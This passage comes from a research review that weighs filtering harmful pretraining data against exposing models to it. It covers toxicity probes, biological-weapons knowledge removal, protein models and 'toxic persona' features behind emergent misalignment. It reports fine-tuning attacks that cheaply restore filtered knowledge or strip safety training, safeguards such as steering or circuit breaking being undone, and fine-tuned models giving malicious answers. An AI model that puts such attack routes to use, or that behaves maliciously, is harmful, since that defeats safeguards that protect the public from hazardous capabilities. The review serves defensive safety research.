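|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics | 20% | 0% |

Safe Beam Search depends on the model's ability to predict the warning tag, so it makes sense that more practice with tags helped. It is harder to explain why waiting helped under ordinary generation. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model learns safety lessons better once it has learned basic language and facts, but they did not test this.

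Starting safety data later also meant that their models were trained on less of it. The researchers reply that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. But there could be an ideal amount, and the models starting at 20% may have come closest to it. A fairer test would give every model the same amount of safety data and change only the schedule.

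Their probes are relevant to the theory of Li and colleagues. The earlier the safety data was introduced, the better a linear probe could separate safe from harmful text in the model's final layer, especially with tags. The models with the clearest separation were the safest under Safe Beam Search, which uses what the model has learned, but not under ordinary generation. A clear internal representation of harm may therefore help mainly when a developer uses it, for example through steering.

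The choice of starting point requires no extra resources once the data is ready. However, only the runs with tags trained the model on original unsafe pages, and the tests measured compliance with harmful requests rather than rudeness. The results therefore offer little guidance on when to introduce raw 4chan posts.

### Does the model need the toxic text or the warning?

Most of these results support showing a model toxic text along with a signal that the text is bad. Models trained with conditional training, MEDA or INST read the raw text, but with labels. The reflections experiment is mainly evidence for the signal, because its educational web pages contained little unsafe text. Rewriting removes the abuse, so it is not evidence for exposure. The 4chan experiment remains the main evidence that unlabelled toxic text can make a model easier to detoxify.

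Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, studied exposure without labels by separating reading toxic text from learning to write it. They object that a model trained with labels still learns to produce toxic text, which an attacker may be able to bring out. In the main version of their own method, the toxic words stay in the text, but the training loss leaves them out:

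$$L=-\sum_{t\,:\,x_t\ \text{not toxic}}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose someone answers the comment about the mayor with "Please don't threaten people." The model isn't trained to write the threat, but it does learn to predict the reply, which is easier if it understands the threat.

The researchers applied this to the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo-1B's pretraining. They replaced about 5% of the data with Reddit documents that the toxicity filter for OLMo's original data would have rejected. They trained one model on these documents in the ordinary way, another with the toxic words left out of the loss, and a third on only their civil sentences. They trained each version three times.

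The model that skipped the toxic words wrote significantly less toxic text than the one with ordinary training, and a probe on its activations was better at recognising toxicity. Training on the civil sentences alone did not improve recognition. This comparison is close to the control missing from the 4chan experiment, and it suggests that a model learns to recognise toxicity from the toxic text itself, not just from a forum's style. The control is imperfect because the civil sentences came to 97 million tokens, compared with 212 million for the full documents.

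Like labelling, the method needs a classifier to score every sentence, but it adds no tokens. It is also one of the few that researchers have tested after post-training. After SFT on 150,000 general examples, models trained this way still had the best combination of low toxicity and good recognition of toxic text. Wang and colleagues therefore showed that reading toxic text improves recognition, but they did not try DPO or steering, so they did not show that it makes a model easier to detoxify.

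## When is filtering still the better choice?

Filtering is the better choice when a developer wants a model to lack specific knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Filtering toxic language makes most sense when people will use the base model directly or are likely to undo much of its post-training. Even then, filtering mostly slows down someone who wants to restore the missing ability. In one recent experiment, restoring it cost less than $80 in computing.

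### Recognising an insult and knowing a recipe

Filtering makes more sense for weapons instructions than for insults, because a model has to recognise an insult to avoid using one, but it can refuse to explain how to make a weapon without knowing how. It only needs to recognise that a question is about weapons, which it can learn from news reports and ordinary biology. If it never learned the steps, neither a clever prompt nor later training can bring them out. Such knowledge is probably also easier to filter out than contempt for other people, because it appears in fewer documents.

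### Removing knowledge of biological threats

The most thorough test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version used the same rule for most of training, but in the final 50 billion tokens it deleted only those documents that a classifier also flagged, which roughly halved the deletions at that stage. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

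They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can get 46% right by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not visibly lower these models' scores on general benchmarks.

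The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas earlier post-training safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text.

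By contrast, Maini and colleagues' filtered model complied with more harmful requests after they fine-tuned it on school mathematics. This difference makes sense because harmless text can make a model more willing to comply, but the model can't learn virology from it.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Adding false biology to the training data worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned the subject's vocabulary from the false documents.

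### Anthropic's weapons filter

Anthropic's researchers filtered out a broader range of material and got a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models on filtered and unfiltered datasets of the same size. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction because it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. Performance on science, code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

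Two-thirds of the measured knowledge therefore survived. The unfiltered model also knew little, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the filter would work on a stronger model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge, which they leave to future work.

A classifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered data and testing it. When the researchers compared classifiers on machine-written test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag was the most accurate. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

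### Deleting words instead of documents

A web page about indoor farming may mention salmonella in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole page, while a token filter can remove only the words about disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One version of token filtering let the model read the medical words but didn't train it to predict them, much like the models that read toxic Reddit posts without learning to write them. The other version replaced the words with a placeholder.

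To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If the filtered model used computation $C_F$ and reached a medical loss of $L_F$, then

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_F}{C_U(L_F)},$$

where $C_U(L_F)$ is the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with placeholders. When developers increase data in step with model size, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 20 million parameters.

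The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn from the few examples a filter misses.

They also fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until each matched the unfiltered one, and did the same to a model treated after pretraining with an unlearning method meant to erase medical knowledge. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned one, but the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. This result is much less favourable to document filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*, possibly because medicine is a broad subject and even a good document filter leaves a lot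 of it in the data.

In another of their tests, a probe could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but in the filtered models it was poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but not to treat some differently from others. A model has to make that kind of distinction with toxic language, for example between a slur in a court report and the same slur aimed at a reader.

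Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument and don't think it should be a developer's only safeguard, but they consider it the safer option as long as post-training safeguards are so easy to break. This seems right for dangerous knowledge, because a filter that removes too much makes the model less useful, while a safeguard that fails could help someone build a weapon. They also suggest that a developer could offer the filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users, since training the missing material back in takes relatively little computation. They expect filtering to work for traits such as a model's character too, but their experiments did not test that.

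### Less than $80 to undo

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured how hard it is to reverse the effects of filtering. Their models learn to fill in missing amino acids in a protein, much as BERT fills in missing words. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, which mutations will damage a protein. The researchers pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

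The filter had the intended effect. From the smallest model size to the largest, predictions for mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. On other proteins, both the filtered and unfiltered models improved by about 0.23.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The largest model regained its ability to fill in viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which would cost $47 to $79. Regaining its ability to predict mutations took less computation, which would cost about $16 to $23 at the same rate. Even fine-tuning on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, closed 63% of the original gap on viral mutations, although an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning still performed better.

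They also estimate that one fine-tuning attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $50 in computing, despite the model's 10,000 steps of resistance. That is far more than the $0.20 Qi and colleagues spent to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, but neither sum would stop a determined attacker.

Restoring a filtered model may take more computation as models get larger. The 3-billion-parameter protein model took three to six times as much as the 650-million-parameter one. However, Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the computation spent on pretraining. In the protein study, larger models needed relatively more to recover at filling in sequences, but that study trained every size on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. The protein study also had only one training run per model, so it would be unwise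 to extrapolate to models a hundred times larger.

Computing costs also don't include the cost of data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that compiling truly dangerous instructions would require rare expertise. By contrast, most viral proteins are in public databases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering biological models slows down or deters adversaries but does not block them. In an experiment it cites, fine-tuning Evo 2, a model of DNA, on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans partly restored the abilities its developers had tried to leave out.

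How long a filter's effect lasts depends largely on how hard the missing data is to obtain. Toxic language is about the easiest case for an attacker, since anyone can download millions of 4chan posts. Filtering can do little against someone who wants a toxic model, but it could still protect people who would otherwise get one by accident.

### Toxic language in released models

Li and colleagues got their largest improvements from steering, which is also the easiest safeguard to lose. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the steering code, and without steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan posts is more toxic than the clean one. Because inference-time intervention adds the same numbers at every token, a developer could store them in the weights. That would prevent people from leaving the steering out by mistake, but anyone who knew where to look could set those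 numbers back to zero.

DPO changes the weights themselves, so it stays in place until someone trains the model further. The earlier inequality shows how much of its effect later training has to undo before the clean model becomes the less toxic of the two. On ToxiGen, DPO lowered the 4chan model's score by 22.05 points and the clean model's by 2.54, while the clean model had started 8.10 points lower. If later training undoes the same share of the reduction in both models, the break-even share is

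$$s^{*}=1-\frac{8.10}{22.05-2.54}\approx 0.58.$$

The break-even share is about 0.53 on RealToxicityPrompts. After SFT, which helped the 4chan model much less, the share is only 0.17 on ToxiGen and 0.13 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Suppose a company fine-tunes both DPO models for customer service and this undoes 86% of the reduction in toxicity, as further training did for Llama 3.1 8B. The clean model would then score about 41 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model about 46. If the fine-tuning undid none of the reduction, as happened with Llama 2 7B, the clean model would stay at 39 and the 4chan model at 27. Nobody has tested whether both models would lose the same share, because nobody has fine-tuned the models from the 4chan experiment further. But if a developer releases weights after only light post-training, filtering looks like the safer choice.

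Some people use base models directly, for example to continue stories. Because these models get no post-training to make up for toxic data, a filtered one is the better choice unless the user needs the model for content moderation. Even a filtered base model is not safe to show to a child.

### The toxic persona

Research on emergent misalignment seems to offer another reason to filter. In emergent misalignment, training a finished model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

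Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They compared the activation of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took the 1,000 whose activation had increased most, and steered the model along each one's direction. The feature with the strongest effect responded most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, which were suppressed when misaligned models were steered away from it.

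Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn such personas during pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad advice then amplifies them. If so, filtering toxic speech from the pretraining data might leave a weaker persona to amplify, and careless fine-tuning might do less harm.

The experiment shows that a feature in an already trained model responds to toxic speech and influences the model's behaviour. The researchers never varied the pretraining data, so it doesn't show that removing toxic speech would remove the feature or prevent emergent misalignment. Even if the feature were removed, another might take its place. Most of the other nine features with strong effects concerned sarcasm or fiction, much of which a toxicity filter would keep.

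The toxic persona also helped the developers detect misalignment. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from the aligned ones, and it rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before behavioural tests found anything wrong. Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse, since about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated it in a model that insecure code had misaligned.

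In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such features to their sources. They found similar features in four open models. Because those models' training data is secret, they searched a million web documents from Olmo 3's training data for the text that activated the features most. The results included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

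Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models on the documents they had found, after light cleaning. At most 4.6% of answers became misaligned, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same material produced about 10% misaligned answers and few incoherent ones. In these tests, fine-tuning on documents about villains was not enough to make a finished model behave like one. But brief fine-tuning of a finished model is very different from pretraining, and the researchers say that the direct test, adding or removing such documents during pretraining, was beyond their budget.

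Tice and colleagues came closer to running that test. They pretrained a model without text about AI, and it still became broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice. A filter that removed toxic speech instead might do better. The toxic persona is a reason to test this, but it isn't yet evidence that filtering works.

### What developers do now

Many developers say they filter harmful text, but few publish evidence that it helps. O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements from several leading developers in 2025 and found that none of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. One of these statements concerned OpenAI's open-weight model of that year. OpenAI wrote in the model's documentation that it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who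 worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

A recent example is Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from the company Reflection. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that pretraining "filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information) and that safety training followed. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures reflect both the filter and the safety training, so they don't measure the filter's effect alone.

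Reflection does give evidence for its choice of quality filters. The usual rules for discarding low-quality pages would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its web collections of science, code and mathematics, so it wrote separate rules for each subject. It also tested changes to its pretraining data on increasingly large models, and kept a change if the models reached the same loss with less computation and did no worse on other tests. It occasionally checked how its latest pretraining choices affected later stages of training.

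This is already close to co-design, and a developer with such a series of models could also use it to test a toxicity filter.

Developers of biological models have published more relevant comparisons. Maiwald and colleagues report that when the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, it became much worse at predicting viral mutations, but its other predictions hardly changed. Anthropic's experiment provides similar evidence for a language model. For toxic language, no developer appears to have compared the same large model with and without a filter after full post-training and published the results, so the widespread use of filtering is weak evidence that it makes finished models less toxic.
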